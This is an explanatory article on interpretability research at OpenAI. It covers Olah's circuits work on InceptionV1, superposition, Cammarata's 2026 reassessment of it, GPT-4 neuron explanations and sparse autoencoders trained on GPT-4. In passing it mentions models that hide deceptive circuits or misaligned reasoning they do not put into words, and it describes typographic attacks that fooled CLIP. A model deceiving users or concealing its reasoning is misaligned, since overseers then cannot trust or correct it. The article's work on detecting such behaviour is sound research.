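# Interpretability research at OpenAI and who led it: from Chris Olah's Clarity team to sparse autoencoders

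## What interpretability researchers look for inside a neural network

Interpretability research explains a neural network's behaviour from its internal workings. Chris Olah led this research at OpenAI until December 2020, when he left to help found a rival company, Anthropic. Jeff Wu and Leo Gao were central to the work on language models that followed, and Dan Mossing has been central to the work since mid-2024.

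Interpretability researchers have faced the same difficulty throughout. Training adjusts millions or billions of numbers in a neural network until it sorts photographs or continues a text well, but nobody writes down the rules it follows or labels what the numbers do.

### Neurons, weights and layers

A neuron is one computing unit of a network. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and outputs a single number, its activation. In many networks, a cut-off called ReLU turns any negative sum into 0. If a neuron with ReLU receives 4 and 3 through weights of 0.5 and −1, the sum is 2 − 3 = −1, so the neuron outputs 0. A positive weight lets an earlier neuron excite a later one, and a negative weight lets it inhibit the later one.

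Neurons are arranged in layers. The first layer receives the input, such as the pixels of a photograph, and each later layer processes the previous layer's activations. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with every input. Researchers also use "activation" for the whole list of numbers that a layer produces. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1, the early layers detect edges and later ones detect textures, patterns and finally parts of objects, according to Google Research's *Feature Visualization* (2017), a short announcement of work by Olah and others.

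A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. Each layer reads that list, computes something from it and adds the result back in. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running total the residual stream. At any point, it is the sum of the original list and the outputs of all previous layers. It holds hundreds of numbers per token in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Even so, its space is limited, because a single layer of neurons typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers per token.

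### Features and circuits

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as a curve, a floppy ear or the topic of a sentence. In the simplest case, one neuron stands for one feature, and its activation measures how strongly the feature is present. A feature can also be spread over several neurons in fixed proportions, such as two parts of one neuron to one part of another. Researchers call such a mixture a direction, because the neurons in a layer define a space with one axis per neuron, and the proportions set a direction in that space. A single neuron is a direction along one axis.

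In *Zoom In* (2020), the first article in OpenAI's series on circuits, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues proposed features as the fundamental units of neural networks. They defined a circuit as a set of features together with the weighted connections between them. One example is a car-detecting neuron in the middle-to-late layers of InceptionV1. Its weights make it respond more strongly to wheels in the lower part of the image region it covers and to car windows in the upper part. Anyone who knows what the earlier neurons respond to can work out this rule from the weights.

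The definition of a feature is still imprecise. "A property that the network represents" doesn't specify which properties count, and researchers mostly decide case by case, by checking whether a person can describe the property and use it to predict when the neuron will fire.

### Two ways to study a neuron

The older approach is to run a large collection of images or texts through the network, record one neuron's activation for each, and look at the inputs that produced the highest activations. If the top twenty photographs all show dogs, the neuron probably has something to do with dogs.

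Feature visualization creates an input that strongly activates a chosen neuron, instead of searching for one. In *Feature Visualization* (2017), Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert start from an image of random noise. A computer calculates which small change to each pixel would raise the neuron's activation, makes all those changes at once, and repeats; their images took 2,560 steps. Without further constraints, this procedure produces fine-grained static that activates the neuron strongly but doesn't resemble anything real. So at each step they also shift, rotate and rescale the image slightly at random, which suppresses patterns that work only at one exact position, and they adjust the pixels in a way that discourages fine static.

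The two methods have different weaknesses. If every top-scoring photograph shows a car on a road, the neuron may be responding to the car or the road. A synthetic image is less ambiguous, since everything in it is there because it raised the activation, but it tends to show a single extreme case. For one InceptionV1 neuron, the plain procedure produced something like the top of a dog's head, including the eyes. When Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert generated several images that had to differ from each other, some had no eyes, and fur texture seemed a better description of what the neuron detected. Real photographs broadly supported this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like surface.

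The inputs that most activate a neuron also depend on which collection of text researchers search. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) examined a language model from Google. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia were reports of historical events with their dates, and those from novels described people pulling out documents, business cards and walkie-talkies. Across 25 randomly chosen neurons and four collections, the researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron. Their "neurons" were entries in the model's final output list, which have no cut-off of their own, and directions picked at random produced the same illusion. The study is therefore good evidence that a tidy set of top examples from one collection proves little, but weak evidence about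 neurons in particular.

Feature visualization has drawn stronger criticism. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict which of two photographs would strongly activate part of a network. People who had seen synthetic images made by feature visualization were right 82% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Those who had instead seen real photographs that strongly activated that part were right 92% of the time.

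In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues tested whether a network processes synthetic images the way it processes photographs. Each neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 stands for one known category, so they compared the activations that a category's visualization and its photographs caused in every earlier layer. Through the first two thirds of the network, the activations for a synthetic cat differed from those for cat photographs about as much as the activations for photographs of unrelated objects did. The similarity rose only in the last third. The test used visualizations of final-layer neurons, so it does not settle how well the method works for the curve and fur detectors in earlier layers.

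Geirhos and colleagues also make a more general mathematical argument. A visualization approximates the input that maximizes a function, and countless different functions are maximized by the same input. Without strong further assumptions about a neuron, even someone who knows which inputs activate it most and least cannot tell whether a new image's activation will be closer to the maximum or the minimum. The researchers advise using visualization to form hypotheses and other methods to confirm them. In *Zoom In*, Olah's group had already used synthetic images to show that a feature causes a neuron to activate, and photographs to check whether the neuron also responds to something else.

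Olah developed much of this toolkit before joining OpenAI. Olah spent four years at Google Brain, Google's AI research group, building tools to visualize networks, according to the host of a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*. These tools included DeepDream (2015), which exaggerates whatever patterns a network detects in a picture. *Feature Visualization* appeared in Distill, an online journal Olah co-founded for clear, often interactive explanations of research. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah and Satyanarayan, March 2018) announced Lucid, a free software library that let anyone make such images.

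### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Both methods turned up polysemantic neurons, which respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Polysemantic neurons make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and Olah and colleagues saw no way to consider those individually. Language models also have polysemantic neurons. The essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites a 2020 study of a small language model whose neurons each fired on 3.6 identifiable patterns on average.

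A leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting them overlap. Olah and colleagues thought they saw this in InceptionV1. One layer has a neuron that detects only cars, but in the next layer the car feature is spread over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. The network had already separated cars from dogs and then mixed them, which suggests that mixing has some use. Cars and dogs rarely appear in the same photograph, so the network can save a neuron by using one for both, and later layers can usually still distinguish them.

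Polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. For example, two neurons might each respond to a different mixture of the same two features. Both neurons are then polysemantic, but the features don't overlap, and a change of coordinates recovers them exactly. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) emphasizes this mechanism in discussing a neuron that fired for clock faces, tall ground-walking birds and combination locks. Superposition is harder to deal with because no change of coordinates can give every feature its own axis.

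A small example shows how overlap can work at all. Suppose a network has to store three features, A, B and C, in only two numbers. It gives each feature an arrow of length 1 in the plane, with 120 degrees between any two:

A = (1, 0), B = (−1/2, √3/2), C = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The network stores an input by adding up the arrows of the features that are present. It reads a feature back by taking the dot product of the stored pair with that feature's arrow, which means multiplying the two first numbers together, multiplying the two second numbers together, and adding the results. The dot product of any arrow with itself is 1, and its dot product with either of the other arrows is −0.5. ReLU then turns negative results into 0.

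| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C | After the cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

With one feature present, the network recovers it perfectly. With two, it recovers each at half strength. With all three, the arrows cancel, so the stored pair is the same as for an empty input.

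This overlap works well only when features are rarely active together. If each feature is present in one input in a hundred, independently of the others, two or more coincide in about three inputs in ten thousand. Storing only A and B cleanly would instead lose C in one input in a hundred. If each feature is present half the time, two or more coincide in half of all inputs, and the scheme works poorly.

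Networks learn such arrangements in training. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks to compress artificial features into fewer numbers and then recover them. A network with two numbers kept only the two most important features when features were often active. Given five equally important features that were each active only 5% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so their dot product is about 0.31. ReLU removes only negative interference, so the networks also learned to subtract a little from every reading. Without a cut-off such as ReLU, storing extra features does not improve a network's overall accuracy.

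These experiments show that superposition occurs in toy networks, where the researchers put in the features and know the right answer. It is less certain how much of this carries over to large models. Elhage and colleagues expected features to overlap in large models too, but were much less sure that they would form the same neat geometric patterns. Language models do seem to meet the conditions for superposition, since many of their features are extremely rare. A moderately famous person, for example, may come up less than once in a million tokens.

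### Why the choice of unit matters

Because of superposition, a network's neurons and features do not match one to one, so a list of the neurons would not show everything the network represents. Researchers have to decide what to study instead of individual neurons.

One answer is to keep studying neurons. They are already part of the network, so researchers don't have to train anything extra or wonder whether the unit is an artefact of their method. The cut-off also makes features somewhat more likely to line up with single neurons, and in the early layers of image networks many do. *NeuronScope* (2026) uses several cooperating AI agents to describe polysemantic neurons in language models. *DUNE* (2026) first collects the inputs that activate a neuron most, much as researchers did a decade ago, and then separates the neuron's meanings. The weakness of studying neurons is that many of them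 are hard to describe. Amodei recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that after he and Olah left OpenAI to found Anthropic, their group found some neurons with clear meanings in language models, but the vast majority mixed many unrelated words and concepts.

The alternative is to train a second network to separate the overlapping features. This is usually a sparse autoencoder, which reconstructs a model's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. It leaves the original model unchanged, and it works on the residual stream. Studying single entries of the residual stream makes little sense, because one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights to match, and get an identical model with different entries. But the second network adds a new source of error, because a unit may look clean as a result of that network's training. In a toy network, researchers can compare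 the recovered units with the features they put in, but a real model has no known features to compare against.

Researchers can also try to train models with less overlap between features from the start. Elhage and colleagues removed superposition from their toy networks with a simple penalty on activations, but the networks performed worse, and they expected a large drop in performance in real-world models.

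The choice of unit matters for safety because anyone arguing that a model contains no circuit for deceiving its users needs a complete list of its features. A list of polysemantic neurons is not enough, since a dangerous feature could be spread thinly across neurons that all appear to represent something else.

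## Chris Olah's Clarity team at OpenAI

Olah's interpretability team at OpenAI was called Clarity. Olah had joined the company by March 2019, when *Activation Atlases*, an article by researchers at Google and OpenAI, listed OpenAI as his affiliation. He probably joined in late 2018, but the exact date is unclear, as is when the team took its name.

Author lists are the best guide to who belonged to the team. Olah wrote *Zoom In* with Nick Cammarata, Ludwig Schubert, Gabriel Goh, Michael Petrov and Shan Carter, and Chelsea Voss co-wrote many of the later articles. But author lists can also include people from outside the team. Alec Radford, best known for OpenAI's GPT language models, co-wrote one of the team's papers because it dealt with a model he had helped to build.

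The Circuits thread, which *Zoom In* opened, ran in Distill from March 2020 to April 2021. Most of it is about InceptionV1, which the team tried to understand in as much detail as possible. Cammarata led the articles on neurons that detect curves, Schubert led one on neurons that detect a change from fine to smooth texture, and Voss led one on how to display weights. Olah defended this close work in the 2021 interview with 80,000 Hours, arguing that neural networks are very easy to misunderstand, so the field needs some findings about pieces small enough to check objectively.

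### Features, circuits and universality

*Zoom In* makes three claims, which Olah and colleagues called speculative: features are the fundamental units of neural networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks, even those trained on different tasks. They called the third claim universality. They also thought that researchers could study features and circuits rigorously.

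Universality matters mainly because, if it holds, a catalogue of the features in one network gives researchers a head start on the next, so they don't have to begin again with every new model. The team found both curve detectors and Schubert's texture-boundary detectors in four image classifiers with different designs: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. Olah told 80,000 Hours that the recurrence of whole circuits was the most remarkable part, since separately trained networks had learned the same connections between the same neurons.

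The team called this evidence anecdotal, and it came only from networks trained to classify similar photographs. Edges and curves are useful to almost any system that processes photographs, so finding them repeatedly is weak evidence that more abstract features recur, or that anything similar happens in language models.

### How InceptionV1 detects a car

The car detector is the simplest circuit in *Zoom In*. InceptionV1 applies each of its detectors at every position in an image, so each layer produces a map for each feature showing where that feature appears. The car detector takes its input from a five-by-five patch of each map in the previous layer, so it has a separate grid of 25 weights for each feature in that layer.

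Three of those features matter most:

- Window detectors excite the car neuron from the top of the patch and inhibit it from the bottom.
- Car-body detectors excite it, most strongly from the bottom.
- Wheel detectors excite it from the bottom and inhibit it from the top.

The neuron adds up these contributions. In a made-up example, a window counts +2 at the top and −1 at the bottom, a wheel counts −1 at the top and +2 at the bottom, and a car body counts +1 anywhere. An upright car scores 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. The same car upside down scores −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0.

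This reading of the circuit depends on the earlier neurons being labeled correctly. If the "wheel" neuron also responds to dinner plates, the rule is wrong, and researchers can't tell from the weights alone. The car neuron also has many weaker inputs that the simple account leaves out.

*Zoom In* describes a more elaborate circuit that detects dog heads. For several layers, InceptionV1 has separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads. Each pathway inhibits the other, and then the two merge in neurons that respond to heads facing either way.

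### The evidence for curve detectors

The team made its most thorough case for curve detectors, a family of neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1. Each neuron responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels in one orientation, and together they cover all orientations. *Zoom In* and the later curve articles offer seven kinds of evidence that these neurons detect curves.

Feature visualizations of the neurons show curves, and the photographs that most activate the neurons contain curves in the expected orientation. The team also drew artificial curves, varying their angle and tightness, and the neurons responded as predicted. When the team gradually rotated an image that activated one detector, that detector's activation fell and the next detector in the family became more active.

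The remaining evidence comes from the connections between neurons. A curve detector's weights excite it when smaller curves and lines follow the path of its curve, and inhibit it when those curves and lines run the other way. Later neurons use curve detectors to detect shapes that contain curves, such as circles and spirals. In *Curve Circuits* (January 2021), Cammarata and colleagues set the weights of a small network by hand, following their account of how the circuit works, and the result behaved much like the trained original.

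The hand-built network is strong evidence because a vague or mistaken explanation would probably have produced a network that didn't work. It also avoids the weaknesses of feature visualization. But curves are an unusually easy case because a researcher can draw one at any angle and know the right answer in advance, which nobody can do for a feature such as irony.

Size was the other obvious limit. Olah acknowledged to 80,000 Hours that the largest circuit the team had carefully understood had about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. He thought recurring patterns would close part of the gap. The curve detectors, for example, are roughly rotated copies of each other, so understanding one is enough to understand the rest. He also suggested looking for larger structures made of many circuits, and said society might pay for a lot of human auditing if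 the stakes were high enough.

### Microscope

In April 2020 OpenAI released Microscope, a free website with visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in eight widely studied image models. Each neuron had its own page, so anyone who wanted to check a statement about one could follow a link. Previously they had to load the model and generate the images, which could take several minutes.

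The site made the team's labels easier to dispute, since a reader who doubted that a neuron detected wheels could look at the neuron directly. The site didn't explain what the neurons did, and its synthetic images had the usual weaknesses of feature visualization.

### Multimodal neurons

The team's best-known later paper is about CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP has one network for images and another for text, trained to produce similar outputs when an image and a caption belong together. To classify a photograph, a user writes several possible captions and CLIP picks the closest match.

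*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (March 2021), by Goh, Cammarata and colleagues, describes neurons in the image network that respond to an idea in several forms. One responds to photographs and drawings of Spider-Man and to images of his written name. Olah told 80,000 Hours about a neuron for yellow that also responds to the words "lemon" and "banana", and a neuron for morning that responds to alarm clocks and pancakes. Neuroscientists had earlier found cells in human brains that respond to both pictures of a famous person and that person's name.

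Because CLIP had learned to recognize written words in images, the researchers could mislead it with text. CLIP classified a photograph of an apple as a Granny Smith with 85.6% confidence. When they stuck a paper label reading "iPod" on the apple, CLIP classified it as an iPod with 99.7% confidence. The researchers also exploited a single neuron that responds to both piggy banks and dollar signs. When they covered a photograph of a poodle with dollar signs, CLIP classified the dog as a piggy bank.

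The poodle example is more informative about interpretability than the apple example because the researchers looked inside the model, predicted a mistake and then produced it. Anyone could have found the iPod trick by chance while playing with CLIP.

### The departure to Anthropic

*Multimodal Neurons* appeared about three months after Olah left OpenAI. On December 29, 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice president of research, was leaving with a handful of colleagues to start a new project, which they expected to focus less on products and more on research. Olah left the same month, according to 80,000 Hours, and Anthropic introduced itself publicly in May 2021.

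Of the people who wrote *Zoom In*, only Olah seems to have left for Anthropic at that point. Cammarata stayed and later started an OpenAI project on explaining neurons in language models. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, from March 2023, lists Goh, Petrov and Voss as authors. Carter's name is on an Anthropic paper from October 2023. It is less clear what Schubert did next.

Explaining the split, Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the founders believed more computing power would keep making models better and that scaling needed to come with work on safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it is unproductive to argue with someone else's vision and better to pursue one's own. Olah may have had other reasons.

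The move also shifted Olah's research to language models. Amodei recalls that the founders decided to apply interpretability to these models, where they soon found simple mechanisms for copying text and continuing patterns. InceptionV1 then received much less attention until Cammarata returned to it.

### Cammarata's 2026 reassessment

In October 2026 Cammarata, by then at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay of about 26,000 words that challenges some of the best-known evidence from his time at OpenAI. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks with Goodfire.

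Cammarata now thinks the neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars is responding to a V shape they have in common, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. If he is right, other V shapes should activate the neuron too, which is easy to test.

Cammarata then turns to the example that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition, a car feature that seemed to spread across several dog neurons. He and Olah had found this circuit in 2019. Cammarata now argues that no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing anything there. He calls the circuit "the only one we showed, and the only one I ever saw", and knows of no other published example with the right structure.

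This is a serious objection to the original example, because superposition is useful to a network only if later layers can separate the overlapping features. It does not affect the experiments on toy networks.

Cammarata also offers experimental evidence from image models. He and Olah could easily interpret almost none of the neurons in the final layer of InceptionV1, which he blames on weak tools and on a design that made the later layers learn badly. When he trained a version of the same size on the same data, but with more modern design features, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

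He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions covered broad categories, such as cars of many kinds, which larger versions divided into specific types of car. Superposition, in which networks pack unrelated features together when they run short of neurons, predicts instead that the smallest versions would have the strangest mixtures. This is some of his best evidence because superposition and ordinary generalization predict different results, though it depends on someone's judgement of what counts as easy to interpret.

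For language models, Cammarata gives estimates from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative activations as well as positive ones, so he counts each sign separately, as a "pole". He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand 2–4%. He adds that these estimates depend on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one job. In 2023, the OpenAI project he started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Both the models and the tools have changed since then, so it is unclear from this comparison which made the difference.

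He attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to what he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron extends from one thing to something related, and then to something related to that. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

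If this is right, researchers can trace how the mixtures inside neurons developed. Even so, a safety monitor that detects this neuron activating still has to determine whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

### Evidence from Goodfire's companion paper

Goodfire published more systematic evidence three weeks after the MIT Technology Review article. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which processes each token with only a few of its many sub-networks, or experts. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the neuron activations in those experts to zero, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence therefore comes from the rare times it activates strongly.

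Next they grouped those occasions by which earlier neurons had caused the activation and which later neurons it affected. Most neurons had a single group, or one that mattered far more than the rest. Some were mixed. For example, one neuron for Colorado occasionally responded to tornadoes. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

They also used AI agents to write a short description of each neuron, then tested the descriptions. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, since random text rarely resembles what a neuron detects. In a harder test, they replaced a neuron's strong activations with values predicted from its description, which repaired 73% of the damage they estimated could be repaired. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly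 than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The sparsity result may not carry over to other models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had to keep only 7.8% of the neurons in the chosen experts, though they left untouched another expert that processes every token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, which has no separate experts, the share was 37.9% for the smallest model and 21.5% for the largest. The share fell as the models grew, but the largest model needed about twenty times as many neurons for each token as the smallest, so larger models may still give researchers more to explain.

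Other researchers have reached similar conclusions about neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, January 2026) reported that neurons describe a language model's computation as sparsely as the units of sparse autoencoders do. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that selected neurons detected harmful text better than keyword searches but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

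Superposition may also occur in only some parts of a model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like it in the residual stream, which has much less room, but thinks that superposition everywhere would cause too much noise through interference. On that view, Cammarata could be right about neurons, and sparse autoencoders could still be useful for the residual stream.

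### Objections from Potts, Hilton and Nanda

MIT Technology Review also reported several objections, which *Media Monitor* paraphrases. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said it didn't make the underlying problems any easier. The companion paper partly answers the first complaint, at least for one model. The second is harder to answer, because a description of every neuron would still not explain how thousands of them work together. Cammarata concedes that the importance of combinations of neurons is an open question and says some readers have taken his claims too far.

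Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who worked with Olah and Cammarata at OpenAI, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field. His figure is far below Cammarata's 90%, but the two may measure different things, since it is much easier to say what makes a neuron activate than to explain how a model produces an answer.

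Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. The results from January 2026 had already made the case for neurons in language models, which gives his view some support. Nanda had also become less committed to full explanations before the essay appeared. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) described how their team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems whose solutions they could test directly.

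Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. It originally aimed to break models down into interpretable parts and explain how those parts interact, much as Clarity had done with InceptionV1. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that the team now concentrates on research likely to help safety work immediately or within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model doesn't put into words.

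## Rebuilding the work on language models, 2021 to 2024

It is unclear who led interpretability at OpenAI in 2021 and 2022, or whether the company still had a separate team for it after Olah left. Cammarata and Goh stayed and contributed to the later work. By 2023 interpretability was part of OpenAI's alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems do what people intend. Jeff Wu and William Saunders were then running the main interpretability project.

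Wu had been at OpenAI since August 2018. According to his résumé, his early work included training the language model GPT-2 and an early version of OpenAI's instruction-following models. Saunders wrote on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, that he joined the Alignment team in 2021 and first worked on using language models to spot mistakes in other models' output. He then developed an idea of Cammarata's into a method for explaining a language model's internals, and OpenAI promoted him to manage a team of four.

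In May 2023 TechCrunch called Saunders "the interpretability team manager at OpenAI", in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Tool Attempts To Explain Language Models' Behaviors*. But in the paper that prompted the report, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) state that Saunders and Wu "led and managed the project", while Wu and Jan Leike managed the people working on it. Saunders places his promotion after his work on the method, so either it had just happened or TechCrunch used the title loosely. Saunders and Wu seem to have shared the leadership in 2023, and Wu managed the researchers on the next large project.

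In July 2023 the Alignment team became Superalignment, which Leike led with Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist. Its task was to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. The interpretability researchers were one group within the team.

### Using GPT-4 to explain neurons

Clarity had studied InceptionV1 by hand, which is impractical for a language model with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Cammarata's idea was to give the job to GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* describes a method with three steps:

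1. GPT-4 receives passages of text along with a neuron's activation on each token, and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. GPT-4 receives the explanation without the activations, and predicts how strongly the neuron will activate on each token of a text. The researchers called this simulating the neuron.
3. A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones and scores the explanation by how well they match.

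Suppose the explanation is "names of fruit" and the text is "She bought an apple and a hammer." The simulation should give a high number for "apple" and roughly zero for everything else. If the real neuron also activates on "hammer", the explanation gets a lower score. Scoring explanations this way improved on reading the top examples and deciding that a label sounded right, because it tested how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations.

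The team applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. According to OpenAI's announcement of the paper, a little over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3%, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. Cammarata later gave 1.7% as the project's most generous count, which would be about 5,200 neurons.

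Part of the problem was GPT-4's explanations, which were worse than those written by people and improved when the researchers had it generate counterexamples and revise. Scores also rose when they trained the model under study with a different activation function, so the neurons were part of the problem too. The method did worse on larger models, which was discouraging for a team that hoped to interpret OpenAI's largest ones.

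A high score could also be misleading. Gao found a neuron that activated at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "the word stop" scored well despite being much too broad. The score depended heavily on recall (the share of a neuron's real activations that an explanation predicts) and too little on precision (the share of predicted activations that really occur).

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the GPT-2 XL explanations more strictly. One test asked whether a neuron activated on all texts about the stated concept and on no others. Another changed the neuron's activation to see whether this affected how the model handled the concept. Even the explanations that GPT-4 was most confident about had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations had little or no effect on how the model handled the stated concepts.

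The second result is less surprising, since the method didn't account for a neuron's effects on the rest of the model. OpenAI gave the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The explanation would be the same whether the neuron helped the model write a capital letter next or count sentences.

Saunders's team of four turned to this problem and built Transformer Debugger, a free tool for examining a model's features in context. Wu, Gao, Cammarata and Dan Mossing are also credited. Saunders resigned on February 15, 2024. He later said he didn't want to work for "the Titanic of AI", as Tangermann reported in *OpenAI Researcher Says He Quit When He Realized the Upsetting Truth*.

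### How a sparse autoencoder works

By 2023 researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere had found that the features sparse autoencoders extracted from small language models were easier to interpret than neurons. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) worked out how to train very large autoencoders and applied them to GPT-4.

A sparse autoencoder takes the list of numbers in the residual stream at one layer, x, and converts it into a much longer list of latents, z. It then tries to rebuild x from those latents. In the standard design, the two halves are:

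Encoder: z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_pre) + b_enc)

Decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_pre

W_enc and W_dec are tables of weights, and b_pre and b_enc are lists of constants, all learned in training. Each of the n latents has one row in the encoder, which determines what activates it, and one direction in the decoder, which it adds to the reconstruction x̂.

Accurate reconstruction isn't enough, because a network with plenty of latents could rebuild x by using nearly all of them at once, and none would need to mean anything. The standard design therefore minimizes

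‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of the sizes of all the latents' activations, multiplied by a constant, λ. The penalty pushes most activations to zero.

The L1 penalty also lowers the activations of latents that should be active. Suppose x consists of one feature at strength 2, and a latent with activation z has exactly the right direction. With λ = 1, training minimizes (2 − z)² + z, which is smallest at z = 1.5, a quarter below the feature's true strength.

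Gao and colleagues removed the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which came from a 2013 paper on autoencoders and which Goh had suggested. The encoder calculates a value for every latent, keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. Training then minimizes only the reconstruction error, so the latent in the example above can take its correct value of 2. Researchers can also set the number of active latents directly instead of searching for a λ that produces it.

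For the same number of active latents, TopK gave more accurate reconstructions than the standard design, and its advantage grew with the size of the autoencoder. In a comparison at 32,768 latents, TopK performed about as well as Gated, a recent alternative from Google DeepMind. A drawback of TopK is that it gives every token exactly k latents, although a full stop probably needs fewer than a technical term.

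### Keeping latents alive

Large autoencoders also had many latents that stopped activating during training. A latent that never activates has no effect on the reconstruction, so ordinary training can't improve it. Gao and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it had not activated in 10 million tokens. Without countermeasures, up to 90% of latents died. Anthropic had trained an autoencoder with 34 million latents, of which only 12 million were alive.

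Two changes solved most of this. The first was to start each latent's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, so that the latent initially responded to the same pattern it added to the reconstruction. Training could later change either set of weights.

The second was an extra training goal for dead latents. The live latents' reconstruction leaves an error, e = x − x̂. The program trains the dead latents that come closest to activating, typically 512 of them, to reconstruct e, so that they learn what the live latents have missed. The extra goal has a small weight, typically 1/32, and increases computation by about 10%.

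In the largest autoencoder, with about 16 million latents, only 7% were dead.

### How error falls with size

Gao and colleagues trained many autoencoders on GPT-4 and fitted a formula for the error that remains at the end of training:

L(n, k) = exp(α + β_k log k + β_n log n + γ log k log n) + exp(ζ + η log k)

The fitted constants are α = −0.50, β_k = 0.26, β_n = −0.017, γ = −0.042, ζ = −1.32 and η = −0.085, with natural logarithms. Guessing the average activations for every input would give an error of 1.

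The formula is easier to read with k fixed. For k = 32, log k is about 3.47, and it reduces to

L(n, 32) ≈ 1.49 × n^(−0.163) + 0.20

| Latents | Part that shrinks with size | Floor | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^17 (131,072) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| 2^20 (about 1 million) | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 2^24 (about 16.8 million) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Each doubling of the number of latents removes about 11% of the part of the error that can shrink. Increasing the number of latents 128-fold, from 2^17 to 2^24, cuts the total error by less than a third. The last row is a prediction because the team lacked the computing power to finish training its largest autoencoder.

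If GPT-4's activations were simply sums of sparse features, a big enough autoencoder should eventually recover nearly everything, leaving almost no floor. The researchers had not expected a floor and added one, at Alec Radford's suggestion, only because it made the formula fit much better. They thought it might reflect noise or some other kind of structure in the activations. A higher k lowers the floor slightly, but the formula only holds while k is small.

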